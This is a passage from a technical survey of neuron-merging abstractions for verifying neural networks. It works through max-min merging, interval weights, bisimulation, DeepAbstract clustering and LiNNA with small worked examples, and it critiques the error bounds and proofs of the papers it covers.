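Raw inputs, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative, and the proof does not apply when they are. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Both neurons are pos and inc, so merging them gives an incoming weight of max(1, −1) = 1 and the output 2·ReLU(x). At x = −1, the merged network outputs 0 and the original outputs 1, so the abstraction is unsound.

If every input has a known lower bound, one can shift the inputs before merging. For x ≥ −1, let x′ = x + 1, which is never negative. The two neurons become ReLU(x′ − 1) and ReLU(1 − x′), and merging them gives 2·ReLU(x′ + 1). This bound is sound but loose. At x = 1, it gives 6 when the true output is 1. The alternative is to leave the first hidden layer unchanged and merge only in later layers.

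#### Adding linear bounds

A verifier that uses linear bounds can run on the merged network as it would on any other. With slope s for the lower line of z3, the upper bound in the running example is

y ≤ 4x − s(2x − 1),

which has a maximum of 4 − s over the input region. Without merging, the bound was 3 − s. The true maximum is 2, so merging contributes an error of 1 and the linear bound contributes 1 − s. A slope of 1 removes the second error, but no slope can remove the first. The two losses add up exactly because merging z1 and z2 leaves z3 unchanged. In a deeper network, merging can also widen the pre-activation ranges of later neurons and make more of them unstable, which then loosens their linear bounds.

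### Comparing several outputs

Many properties compare outputs with one another. For example, to prove that the second output used earlier, y′ = z3 − z1, never exceeds y, we need an upper bound on y′ and a lower bound on y, so a network that raises both outputs does not help.

Elboher and colleagues therefore encode the comparison in a single output. Here we can add a neuron

t = ReLU(y′ − y) = ReLU(2·z3 − 2·z1 − z2),

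which is positive exactly when the property fails. Raising z1 or z2 now lowers the output, so both are dec neurons. Merging them gives an incoming weight of min(1, 2) = 1 and an outgoing weight of −3. The abstract network computes ReLU(2·z3 − 3·ReLU(x)), which is zero throughout [0, 1], so the property holds for the original network.

Logical combinations need a few more neurons. To check whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃ for some input, Elboher and colleagues add ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and make their sum the new output. The sum is positive exactly when at least one comparison holds.

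The example also illustrates Chau and colleagues' objection that the abstract network depends on the property. Merging z1 and z2 gave ReLU(2x) with weight 2 for an upper bound on y, but ReLU(x) with weight −3 for the comparison.

### Interval weights

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) obtains both upper and lower bounds from a single abstract network. This network, called an interval neural network, has an interval instead of a number on each edge and bias. Its output for a given input is the set of all results that can be obtained by choosing one value from each interval.

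Their merge rule works on a partition of each layer into groups. Suppose a group A contains n neurons and a group B lies in the next layer. The edge from A to B receives the interval

[n × smallest weight, n × largest weight],

where the minimum and maximum run over all edges from neurons in A to neurons in B. The bias interval of B runs from the smallest to the largest bias in the group. If two groups of two neurons have the weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 between them, for instance, the new interval is [14, 22]. The input and output layers remain unmerged.

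Merging z1 and z2 gives an incoming interval of [1, 2]. Both outgoing weights are 1, so the outgoing interval is 2 × [1, 1], which is 2. At x = 1, the merged neuron takes a value in [1, 2] and z3 equals 1, so y lies in [1, 3]. Over the whole input region, the output lies between 2x − z3 and 4x − z3, which gives a range of [0, 3]. The upper limit is the same as with max-min merging.

The factor n accounts for the number of neurons that contributed to the sum before the merge. Without it, the outgoing weight would be 1 and the output at x = 1 would lie in [0, 1], which excludes the true value of 2.

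#### Why the true output is always included

The proof represents a group by the average of its neurons' values. Suppose neurons with non-negative values v₁, …, vₙ send their values along edges with weights w₁, …, wₙ. The merged neuron must contribute the same total, so its outgoing weight must equal

w = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / v̄, where v̄ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n.

This is n times a weighted average of w₁ to wₙ, so it lies inside the interval. If all the values are zero, any weight in the interval works. The merged neuron can also take the average value v̄, because its incoming intervals contain every weighted average of the original neurons' weights and biases. In the example at x = 1, the average of z1 and z2 is 1.5, so an incoming weight of 1.5 and an outgoing weight of 2 give the correct contribution of 3.

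Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging step for arbitrary real numbers, but it fails when the values have mixed signs. With values 1 and −1 and weights 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 1 but the average value is 0, so no weight can reproduce the sum. The soundness theorem still holds for every input, including negative ones, because ReLU neurons never output negative values and the inputs are not merged. The merged |x| network, for example, computes 2·ReLU(wx) with w anywhere in [−1, 1]. At x = −1, its output range is [0, 2], which contains the true output of 1.

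Interval weights also avoid the splitting step, since any neurons in a layer can share a group. But merging neurons with different outgoing weights can lose a lot of precision. If the outgoing weights are 1 and 3, max-min merging uses their sum, 4, while the interval is [2, 6]. The loss is greater when the signs differ. Merging z2 and z3 gives an outgoing interval of [−2, 2], so the output at x = 1 can be anywhere in [−3, 5].

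#### Computing the output range

An interval network still needs a solver to find its largest and smallest outputs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal write it as a mixed-integer linear programme. The obstacle is that a variable weight times a variable neuron value is not linear. They remove the weight variable by using only the ends of its interval. For a neuron with value m, inputs xᵢ, weight intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ] and bias interval [b₁, b₂], the constraints are:

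- m ≥ 0 and m ≥ Σ lᵢxᵢ + b₁
- m ≤ Σ uᵢxᵢ + b₂ + Mq
- m ≤ M(1 − q)

Here q is either 0 or 1, and M is a number at least as large as any pre-activation in absolute value. When q = 0, the neuron is active and m lies between the two weighted sums, and when q = 1, the last constraint forces m to zero. The input region must be bounded, since otherwise no finite M would be large enough.

This encoding also needs non-negative inputs, although the abstraction doesn't. For negative xᵢ, the upper end of the weight interval gives the smaller product. In the |x| example at x = −1, the first line requires m ≥ 1, but neither value of q allows m to exceed 0. The solver then finds no solution for this input and leaves it out of the computed range, which makes the result unsound. Shifting the inputs before merging avoids the problem.

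A test on one ACAS Xu network shows that the choice of grouping matters. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal reduced the network's hidden layers to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons and tried 30 random groupings for each size. The upper bound on the output fell as the number of abstract neurons grew, but even with only two, it varied by a factor of two between groupings. Without abstraction, the solver didn't return an answer. The paper leaves open how good the bound would be with a carefully chosen grouping.

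With interval weights, the merged neuron's contribution to y still depends partly on the input. At x = 0.1, it is between 0.2 and 0.4. By contrast, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* stores the contribution of merged neurons as a fixed interval in the next layer's bias. For z1 and z2 over [0, 1], that interval would be [0, 3] at every x.

### Other sets of weights and other activation functions

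In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) generalise this construction by allowing other descriptions of the possible weights and working out which activation functions keep the result sound.

Separate intervals lose any relation between weights. Suppose the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) feed three outputs: their sum, the first neuron alone and the second neuron alone. The first output then always equals the sum of the other two. After merging, the outgoing weights can be (2, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 2), depending on which neuron represents the group. Separate intervals for these weights are 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2], which also allow (2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), so a verifier can no longer prove that the first output equals the sum of the other two.

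An octagon here is a set defined by limits on single weights and on sums and differences of two weights. It can express the constraint that the second and third weights add up to 2, so merging preserves the relation between the outputs. Polyhedra allow arbitrary linear inequalities between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur call the general construction an abstract neural network, and interval neural networks are the special case that uses intervals and ReLU.

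To build the weight set, their algorithm considers every way to average the rows and columns of the weight matrix within the groups. It multiplies each column by the size of the group it came from and encloses all the results in the chosen type of set. There are infinitely many averages, but for convex sets the algorithm only needs to try each way of choosing one representative per group, because a convex set that contains the resulting matrices also contains the averages.

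We can't leave out the averages. In the example with three outputs, suppose we keep only the incoming weights 1 and −1 and the two outgoing vectors above. At x = 1, the merged neuron outputs 1 or 0, so the first output is 2 or 0. The true value is 1, which requires an incoming weight of 0.5.

#### Conditions on the activation function

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging is sound for every input if each activation function meets two conditions:

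- Its outputs are never negative.
- For any inputs a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, some b between a₁ and aₙ satisfies f(b) = (f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ))/n.

The second condition ensures that a merged neuron can take the average value the proof requires. Every continuous function satisfies this condition. ReLU and sigmoid satisfy both conditions.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, violates the first condition. With a constant of 0.5, the hidden neurons in the three-output example equal 1 and −0.5 at x = 1, so the second and third outputs have opposite signs. The merged network multiplies its only hidden value by non-negative weights, so its outputs can't have opposite signs and it misses the true output.

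A threshold function that returns x for x ≥ 1 and zero otherwise violates the second condition. At x = 1, the merged neuron can output only 0 or 1, so the first output is again 0 or 2 instead of 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that the construction is unsound for some network and grouping whenever the activation function takes both positive and negative values or violates the averaging condition, provided the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals.

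Both problems can be fixed. If an activation function's outputs never fall below −C on the input region, one can add C to them and subtract its effect in the next layer, using at most one extra neuron per layer. The new network agrees with the original on that region and has only non-negative activations. For tanh, C = 1 works for every input, so the guarantee remains global. Leaky ReLU is unbounded below, so its guarantee covers only the bounded region used to find C. For the threshold function, one can fill the jump by allowing any output between 0 and 1 at x = 1.

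Chau and colleagues write that nobody has investigated the practicality of interval neural networks or their generalisation. The ACAS Xu test is a small counterexample for intervals, but the criticism is fair for octagons and polyhedra. Sotoudeh and Thakur published code but did not measure verification times, and tighter weight sets might take more time to analyse than they save.

### Bisimulation

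Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where it relates two systems that can match each other's behaviour step by step. Prabhakar (2021) adapts it to neurons in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*. A partition of the neurons is a bisimulation if any two neurons in the same group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same pre-sum (total incoming weight) from each group in the previous layer.

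Comparing total weights makes the definition more flexible than comparing individual weights. Suppose two neurons always take equal values and form a group. A neuron that receives their values with weights 1 and 3 is equivalent to one with weights 2 and 2, because both totals are 4. When a group is merged, the new neuron keeps the bias and pre-sums of one representative, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the old outgoing weights. If the inputs remain separate, the reduced network has exactly the same output as the original for every input and any activation function.

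Prabhakar also gives an algorithm for the smallest network that a bisimulation can produce. It first groups the neurons of each layer by activation function and bias, then keeps splitting groups whose members have different pre-sums until there are none left to split. It runs in time of order r(m + n log n), where n is the number of neurons, m the number of edges and r the number of neurons that remain. In the running example, no two hidden neurons share both weight and bias, so the algorithm removes no neurons.

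δ-bisimulation relaxes the definition by allowing biases and pre-sums to differ by up to δ. This permits more merging, but there may no longer be a single best partition. With incoming weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and δ = 0.2, one can merge the first two neurons or the last two, but not all three. The reduced network also depends on which neuron represents each group.

Chau and colleagues restate the definition by comparing individual weights. The two versions agree when the previous layer is unmerged, but under the restated version, weights of 1 and 3 would not be equivalent to weights of 2 and 2, even though both pairs sum to 4.

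#### What δ leaves out

In the running example, every pair of hidden neurons requires δ = 1. The consequences of merging them are quite different.

| merged pair | difference in weight | difference in bias | output after merging | largest error on [0, 1] | largest error on [0, 10] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 0 | 2x − z3 or 4x − z3 | 1 | 10 |
| z1 and z3 | 1 | 1 | 2x | 0.5 | 9 |
| z2 and z3 | 0 | 1 | x | 1 | 1 |

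Merging z3 with either of the other neurons gives an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the merged neuron has no effect and the output loses its bend at x = 0.5. Merging z1 and z2 preserves the bend but gives the wrong slope, even though z2 = 2·z1 exactly and they are the only pair that could be combined without error. δ doesn't distinguish this pair from the other two.

The problem comes partly from how the network's weights are scaled. Since ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), we can give z2 an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 without changing any output. Then z1 and z2 are exactly bisimilar, and merging them gives 3·ReLU(x) − z3, which is the original function. Max-min merging is also exact on the rescaled network. Interval weights don't benefit, because the outgoing weights 1 and 2 become the interval [2, 4], which again gives [1, 3] at x = 1. Rescaling ReLU neurons before comparing them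 would therefore help two of the three constructions, but only for neurons that are close to positive multiples of one another.

#### The error bound

Prabhakar bounds the difference between the original and reduced outputs. For an input v and a network with k layers after the input layer, the bound uses two constants:

a = L·n·‖W‖ and b = L(p·Λ·‖v‖ + 1)δ.

L is the maximum steepness of the activation functions, which is 1 for ReLU. n is the width of the widest layer, ‖W‖ is the largest absolute weight, and p is the largest number of groups in a layer. Λ is an upper bound on how fast any layer's values can change relative to the input, and ‖v‖ is the largest absolute input value.

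The theorem's bound as printed, [(2/a)ᵏ − 1]·b/(2a − 1), can't be correct. For the merge of z1 and z2, p = 2, Λ = 3, a = 3 × 2 = 6 and k = 2. At x = 1 with δ = 1, b is 7, so the formula gives about −0.57, but an error can't be negative.

The proof contains the correct formula. It starts with an error of zero and shows that the bound after each layer is 2a times the previous bound plus b. After k layers, this gives

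[(2a)ᵏ − 1]·b/(2a − 1),

so the slash in 2/a is a misprint. The corrected bound is 91 in the example, where the actual error is 1. Much of the excess comes from applying the worst constants of the whole network to every layer.

The factor of 2 also seems avoidable. Prabhakar doubles the error after each layer so that the original neurons in a group satisfy a closeness condition, but the proof for a single layer uses only their distance from the merged neuron. Without the doubling, the bound in the example falls to 49. Using each layer's own width and weights lowers it to 11.

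The theorem allows merged inputs that differ slightly, but the formula has no term for that difference and the proof sets it to zero, so the bound is safe only if merged inputs are equal or the inputs remain separate. The bound also assumes that the values in every layer are at most Λ‖v‖, which can fail when biases are positive. If v = 0, the formula reduces b to Lδ, but a neuron with a bias of 1,000 still outputs 1,000, and a weight difference of δ on its outgoing edge changes the next layer by 1,000δ. Replacing Λ‖v‖ with the largest activation in the original network fixes this. In the running example, all hidden neurons are zero at x = 0, so the problem doesn't arise.

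With these corrections, the bound holds for every input but can grow with the size of the input, so a verifier must restrict inputs to a bounded region to get a single number. Depth is the greater obstacle. For six hidden layers of 50 neurons with weights no larger than 1 in absolute value, 2a is 100 and k is 7, so the bound is about 10¹² times b, and the guarantee would be too weak to use even for a tiny δ.

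One can instead compute the error for a particular input region. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) uses the same name for a relation between two whole networks. It joins the large and small networks into one that gives both the same input, then computes the set of possible differences between their outputs. For the merge of z1 and z2, an exact analysis of the difference over [0, 1] would return the true error of 1. But the joined network contains every neuron of the original, so this method still has to analyse the large network that abstraction was supposed to replace.

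## Merging neurons that behave alike on sample inputs

Two neurons with quite different weights can take nearly the same values on every input a network normally receives. DeepAbstract, the method of Ashok and colleagues, finds such neurons by running the network on a set of samples. They reason that many tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, have a finite number of interesting inputs, and that the network mainly has to work well on these and their neighbourhoods. The interesting inputs form the I/O set X.

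### Clustering the activations

The algorithm goes through the hidden layers in order, starting next to the input. In each layer it takes four steps.

1. Run every sample through the network, with all earlier merges already in place, and record each neuron's activations as a vector.
2. Divide the vectors into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that tries to make the squared distances within clusters small.
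3. Keep the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster as its representative.
4. Add the outgoing weights of the cluster's other neurons to those of the representative, and delete the other neurons.

The representative keeps its own incoming weights and bias. In the running example with X = {0, 0.5, 1} and K = 2, the best clustering puts z1 and z3 together. As before, merging them leaves an output of 2x, which is correct at x = 0 and x = 1 but 0.5 too low at x = 0.5. The algorithm does not use the exact relation z2 = 2·z1. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance ignores linear dependencies and expect that a method using them could produce far smaller networks.

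To choose K, a binary search looks for the smallest number of clusters in each layer that keeps the network's accuracy above a threshold. The search relies on accuracy falling steadily as K falls. Accuracy may not do so, and the search can then miss the best value, but Ashok and colleagues found it a good enough substitute for trying every K. They expected merges near the output to do the least damage, because the resulting errors pass through fewer layers. However, the search starts at the first hidden layer, where it could use up much of the permitted loss in accuracy. It also never checks how far apart the neurons in a cluster are, although the error bounds depend on this distance.

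### Error bounds on the samples

Let aᵢ be the activation vector of neuron i and aᵣ that of its representative. The distance εᵢ = ‖aᵢ − aᵣ‖ measures how much the merge changes neuron i on the samples. If e⁽ˡ⁾ is the error that has accumulated in layer l, the first theorem of Ashok and colleagues bounds the error in the next layer by

|e⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾| ≤ |W⁽ˡ⁾e⁽ˡ⁾| + ε⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ for every input in X.

The first term is the error from layer l, and the second is the error that merging adds in layer l + 1. In the example, z1 replaces z3 with an error of at most 0.5. The outgoing weight of z3 is −1, so the output error is also at most 0.5, and it reaches this bound at x = 0.5.

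Applying the bound over several layers requires replacing the weights with their absolute values, because after the first step only the size of each error is known, not its sign. Suppose two neurons have errors of at most 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Using the signed weights with 0.5 for both errors gives a bound of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, but if the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, the next layer's sum changes by 1.

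The proof also contains a false intermediate step, which bounds the change in a ReLU's output by ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾e⁽ˡ⁾). If an error lowers a pre-activation from 2 to 1, the output changes by 1, but the claimed bound is ReLU(−1), which is zero. The theorem still holds because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input. Sigmoid and tanh have the same property, so the theorem's bound holds for them too.

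Using the Euclidean distance makes the bound looser than necessary. The theorem concerns one sample at a time, so the bound could use the largest difference on any single sample instead. If two neurons differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 samples, the largest difference is 0.01 but the Euclidean distance is 1. Adding samples can therefore weaken the bound even when the neurons are at least as similar on the new samples as on the old ones.

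### From a sample to its neighbourhood

A robustness query also covers inputs near the sample. The second theorem therefore adds a term for a perturbation δ of the input:

|e_total| ≤ |W̃⁽ᴸ⁾ … W̃⁽¹⁾δ| + |e⁽ᴸ⁾|,

where W̃ denotes the weights of the merged network. This formula is false as printed, even if no neurons have been merged. Take y = z1 + z2 − z3 at x = 0.25 and raise x by 0.25. The product of the weight matrices is 1·1 + 1·2 − 1·2 = 1, so the theorem allows a change of 0.25. The output actually rises by 0.75, from 0.75 to 1.5, because z3 is inactive and doesn't cancel the contribution of z2. With absolute values, the product is 5 and the bound is 1.25, which is correct.

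The corrected theorem still isn't enough to answer a robustness query about the original network. For example, suppose the output is y′ = z3 − z1, with X = {1} and the input region [0.5, 1.5]. At x = 1, z1 and z3 both equal 1, so ε is zero. Merging them gives an outgoing weight of zero, so the merged network outputs 0 everywhere. The original network computes (2x − 1) − x = x − 1 on this region, so its output ranges over [−0.5, 0.5].

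The theorem gives an error of zero here, which is correct for the two values it compares, since the merged network's output at the perturbed input and the original network's output at the sample are both zero. But the query is about the original network at the perturbed input, where the output can be 0.5. Ashok and colleagues suggest a "direct (but naïve)" robustness check based on this theorem, which tests whether one output stays above all the others after allowing for the error. With absolute weights, this check is valid if the merged network is the one deployed, but it doesn't prove anything about the original network.

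### Lifting DeepPoly's bounds

For proofs about the original network, Ashok and colleagues combine merging with the linear bounds of DeepPoly. They run DeepPoly on the merged network over the input region, then widen the resulting bounds to allow for the merged neurons. They call this lifting the proof. If W̃₊ and W̃₋ contain the positive and negative weights of the merged network, the lifted upper bound for a hidden layer is

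û⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, W̃₊(û⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + ε⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + W̃₋(l̂⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ − ε⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + b̃⁽ˡ⁾).

The formula for the lower bound l̂ swaps û + ε and l̂ − ε, and the output layer omits the maximum with zero. For a representative, ε must mean the largest distance within its cluster, since its distance from itself is zero.

In the worked example, DeepPoly bounds the two outputs of the merged network by [5, 13] and [0, 4], so the first output is always larger. Lifting widens these ranges to [5 − 2ε, 13 + 2ε] and [−ε, 4 + ε]. The proof carries over only if 5 − 2ε > 4 + ε, which requires ε < 1/3.

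The general formula and the worked example don't seem to describe the same calculation. The formula starts from the input region and uses only the numerical ranges of the previous layer, so it is interval propagation with extra widening. Applied to the running example over [0, 1] without merging anything, it gives [−1, 3], while DeepPoly can prove [0, 2]. The worked example instead adds the widening to DeepPoly's output bounds. The experiments probably used DeepPoly's bounds too, because interval propagation through six wide layers would rarely be tight enough to verify an image.

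#### What the proof assumes

According to the theorem, the lifted bounds contain the bounds DeepPoly would compute on the original network. The proof goes layer by layer and depends on two assumptions that don't appear in the theorem.

One assumption in the proof is that distances measured on samples also hold over the whole input region. According to the proof, the definition of ε guarantees that the representative's upper bound plus ε is at least as large as the upper bound of every other neuron in its cluster. But ε is measured only on X, and the upper bounds are for the whole region. For y′ on [0.5, 1.5], the upper bounds are 1.5 for z1 and 2 for z3, and ε is zero. If z1 is the representative, the guarantee would require 1.5 ≥ 2, which is false. The lifted range is then [0, 0], and one would wrongly conclude that y′ never exceeds 0.1.

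The other assumption is that the outgoing weights within a cluster don't cancel. The proof equates the positive part of their sum with the sum of their positive parts, which is correct only if all the weights have the same sign. The earlier example y isolates this problem when X = {0, 0.5, 1} and the region is [0.25, 0.75], around the sample 0.5. Here z1 and z3 never differ by more than 0.5, so the measured ε is valid throughout the region. But the formula multiplies ε by the sum of their outgoing weights, which is zero. The lifted range is therefore the range of 2x, [0.5, 1.5], whereas the original output reaches 1.75 at x = 0.75.

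To fix both problems, one can compute the error layer by layer as in the first theorem, but with the absolute values of the original weights and with distances that hold over the entire region. One then adds the final error to DeepPoly's output range for the merged network. For y′, z1 and z3 differ by at most 0.5 on [0.5, 1.5], so the range becomes 0 ± 0.5, which is exact. For y, the range becomes [0, 2], which contains the true range of [0.75, 1.75].

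Finding distances between neurons that hold over the whole region is difficult. Suppose the difference between two neurons changes by at most k per unit of input, and every point in the region lies within a distance ρ of some sample. Then the largest difference on the samples plus kρ is a valid bound. In the y′ example, k = 1 and ρ = 0.5, which gives the correct bound of 0.5 from a single sample. In a deep network, k can become very large, because each layer can amplify a change in the input. Reducing ρ with more samples is impractical for images, because a region in which each of 784 pixels can vary has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and each corner would need a nearby sample.

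Errors on ordinary unseen images can exceed the sampled distances. Chau and colleagues tested a related semantic method on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, after removing 30% of the neurons. They divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training data. For some neurons, this ratio exceeded 1 on at least one image, although its geometric mean over 100 images was very small. Sampled distances therefore describe typical behaviour well, but a proof must also cover the exceptions. An adversary who searches for a harmful perturbation might find larger errors than these natural images produced.

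### How much could be removed

In experiments published in 2020, Ashok and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on MNIST and merged neurons while keeping the drop in accuracy on test images to at most 1%. They left out the ACAS Xu networks because data for the I/O set was hard to obtain and because they expected such compact networks to contain little redundancy.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | neurons removed | drop in accuracy |
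|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 15.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 × 100 | 15.5% | 0.41% |
| 5 × 100 | 21.2% | 0.21% |
| 6 × 100 | 13.3% | 0.10% |
| 6 × 50 | 5.7% | 0.10% |
| 6 × 200 | 30.2% | 0.10% |
| 6 × 300 | 39.9% | 0.20% |
| 6 × 1000 | 61.7% | 0.01% |

The reduction rate rose strongly with width but showed no clear trend with depth. Ashok and colleagues conjectured that a layer needs a certain minimum number of neurons and that any more are redundant. Their layer-by-layer results support this near the output. When they merged neurons until accuracy was about 95%, the last three of six layers shrank to about 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. The totals in the table fit the conjecture less well, because wider networks kept more neurons even though they lost a larger share. About 280 neurons remained in the 6 × 50 network and about 2,300 in the 6 × 1000 network.

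The merged networks were also faster to verify. DeepPoly did not finish within an hour on the original 6 × 1000 network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the merged one, after 214 seconds of merging. These runs did not include lifting, so the proofs apply only to the merged network.

### When the proofs stopped carrying over

In a separate experiment, Ashok and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 6 × 300 network, using 200 images. DeepPoly alone proved the original network robust for 197 of them in 48 minutes. They then removed different numbers of neurons from the last four hidden layers and counted the images for which they could lift the proof from the reduced network to the original.

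| Removed from layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 | share of all neurons | proofs lifted | time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 25, 100, 100 | 13.3% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 25, 100, 100 | 13.9% | 190 | 36 min |
| 15, 50, 100, 100 | 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 25, 50, 100, 100 | 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 25, 100, 100, 100 | 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 50, 100, 100, 100 | 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

At a reduction of 19.4%, DeepPoly verified 196 images on the merged network, but none of these proofs carried over to the original. In the accuracy experiment, a network of the same size lost only 0.2% of its accuracy at about twice that reduction (39.9%). Ladner and Althoff later wrote, similarly, that 80–90% of the neurons remain when DeepAbstract is used with formal error bounds.

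Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, and the errors of many merged neurons partly cancel on a real image. A lifted proof must cover the case where every error takes its largest value and acts in the most harmful direction. Suppose merging removes 100 neurons from the last hidden layer, each with a distance of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the errors have random signs, the output typically changes by about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a change of 1. Errors in earlier layers pass through more weight matrices, so the gap can grow further.

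The number of proofs probably fell so suddenly, from 190 to 63 and then to zero, because the widening is similar for every image. The distances come from the I/O set and don't depend on the image, so lifting subtracts roughly the same amount from each image's safety margin. This margin is the gap between the correct output's lower bound and the other outputs' upper bounds. Once the amount subtracted exceeds most of the margins, most of the proofs fail together.

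The number of lifted proofs depended on where neurons were removed as well as how many. Removing 50 neurons from layer 4 instead of 25 did not reduce the number of lifted proofs, whereas removing ten more from layer 3 reduced it by five. A 14.7% reduction therefore allowed more lifted proofs than a 13.9% reduction.

We cannot tell from these counts whether any lifted proof was wrong. DeepPoly had verified 197 of the same 200 images directly, so at least 192 of the 195 best-case results had an independent proof. The proofs at 19.4% failed because the widening was too large, whereas proofs can be unsound when the measured distances are too small. Replacing the sampled distances with valid ones might loosen or tighten the bounds. They could tighten because the Euclidean distance over many samples can exceed the largest difference in the region.

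In the best case, shrinking the network by 14.7% cut verification time by a quarter. Clustering and merging took 13 seconds and lifting took 5 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for DeepPoly. Ashok and colleagues concluded that this left ample time for a more powerful way of finding redundant neurons than k-means.

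## Replacing a neuron by a linear combination of others

Clustering compares neurons in pairs, so it misses redundancy that involves three or more of them. Mohr, in *Semantic VS Syntactic Abstraction of Neural Networks*, gives the example of three neurons with the activation vectors (4, 0, 0, 4), (1, 2, 3, 1) and (6, 4, 6, 6). The third vector is the first plus twice the second, so this combination can replace the third neuron without changing the output on these four inputs. Clustering them into two groups would merge the first two neurons instead, because their vectors are the closest pair.

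LiNNA (Linear Neural Network Abstraction), the method of Chau and colleagues, uses such relations. In each hidden layer, it keeps some neurons as a basis and replaces every other neuron in that layer with a weighted sum of the basis neurons. One basis neuron can contribute to many of these sums, whereas a cluster's representative replaces only the neurons in its own cluster. The basis could in principle include neurons from other layers, but common neural network software supports connections that skip layers less efficiently.

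### Coefficients and outgoing weights

Suppose we have already chosen the basis. LiNNA runs the I/O set X through the network and records an activation vector for every neuron. For each removed neuron i, it looks for coefficients αᵢⱼ that make the sum of αᵢⱼzⱼ over the basis neurons j as close as possible to zᵢ on the samples. It then adds the removed neurons' outgoing weights to those of the basis. If Wⱼ is the column of outgoing weights of neuron j, the new column is

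W̃ⱼ = Wⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢⱼWᵢ,

where the sum runs over the removed neurons. The basis neurons keep their incoming weights and biases, so the result is an ordinary, smaller network that any verifier can read.

In the running example, let z1 be the only basis neuron and X = {0.5, 1}. The activation vectors are (0.5, 1) for z1, (1, 2) for z2 and (0, 1) for z3. Since z2 = 2·z1, its coefficient is 2, and replacing z2 raises the outgoing weight of z1 from 1 to 1 + 2·1 = 3. As before, this replacement is exact for every input, whereas merging z1 and z2 into one representative is not.

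No multiple of (0.5, 1) equals (0, 1), so removing z3 causes an error. LiNNA's default is orthogonal projection, which minimises the sum of squared differences. If the columns of the matrix A are the basis neurons' activation vectors, the coefficients for neuron i are

αᵢ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀzᵢ.

With one basis neuron, this reduces to the dot product of the two vectors divided by the squared length of the basis vector, here 1/1.25 = 0.8. The outgoing weight of z3 is −1, so the weight of z1 falls from 3 to 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The abstract network computes 2.2x, which is 0.4 too low at x = 0.5 and 0.2 too high at x = 1. K-means with a single cluster would instead keep z1 with an outgoing weight of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output would be x, which is 1 too low on both samples.

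The alternative is linear programming, which minimises the sum of absolute differences. For each sample, the difference between the weighted sum and zᵢ equals β⁺ − β⁻, where both variables are non-negative, and the programme minimises the sum of all the β's. Neither criterion minimises the largest difference across the samples, which LiNNA's error theorem uses. A linear programme could minimise it too, with a single variable that bounds the difference on every sample.

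| What the coefficient of z3 minimises | coefficient | output | error at x = 0.5 | error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared differences (projection) | 0.8 | 2.2x | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| absolute differences (LiNNA's linear programme) | 1 | 2x | 0.5 | 0 |
| largest difference | 2/3 | 2.33x | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The formulas contain no constant term. If a neuron outputs 5 on every sample, one could remove it without error on those samples by adding 5 times its outgoing weights to the biases of the next layer. LiNNA must instead approximate the constant with a linear combination of neurons whose outputs vary.

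### Choosing the basis

Finding the best basis of a given size is a version of the column subset selection problem, which is NP-complete, so Chau and colleagues use two heuristics.

The greedy heuristic starts with every neuron in the basis. In each round, it tries removing each remaining neuron, measures how well the rest of the basis reproduces the whole layer's activations, and drops the neuron whose removal worsens the reproduction least. It compares candidates from all layers, so it also determines how many neurons each layer keeps. To halve a network with three layers of 100 neurons each, it assesses about 34,000 candidates.

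The printed algorithm contains a mistake that would stop it after one removal. It sets the smallest error found so far to infinity before the first round but never resets it. A smaller basis can't fit a layer better than a larger one, so no candidate in later rounds can have a lower error than the first round's best. The search needs to reset this value in each round and skip neurons it has already removed. The documentation of the code, *LiNNA*, by Chau, Mohr and Křetínský, describes the intended procedure under the name "greedy_pruning". It also describes a variant that starts from an empty basis and adds neurons one at a time.

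The variance heuristic keeps the neurons in each layer whose activations vary most over the samples, on the assumption that these carry the most information. It needs only one pass through the network, but the user has to decide separately how many neurons to keep in each layer.

A neuron with high variance can still be redundant. With X = {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75}, the sums of squared deviations are 1.25 for z2, 0.31 for z1 and 0.19 for z3. If two neurons are kept, the variance heuristic selects z1 and z2, which are multiples of each other, so the inverse in the projection formula doesn't exist. Chau and colleagues handle this by replacing dependent neurons directly, but here that leaves only one neuron to represent z3. The output becomes about 2.57x, which is 0.21 too low at x = 0.5. The greedy heuristic would remove z1 or z2 without any error and keep z3.

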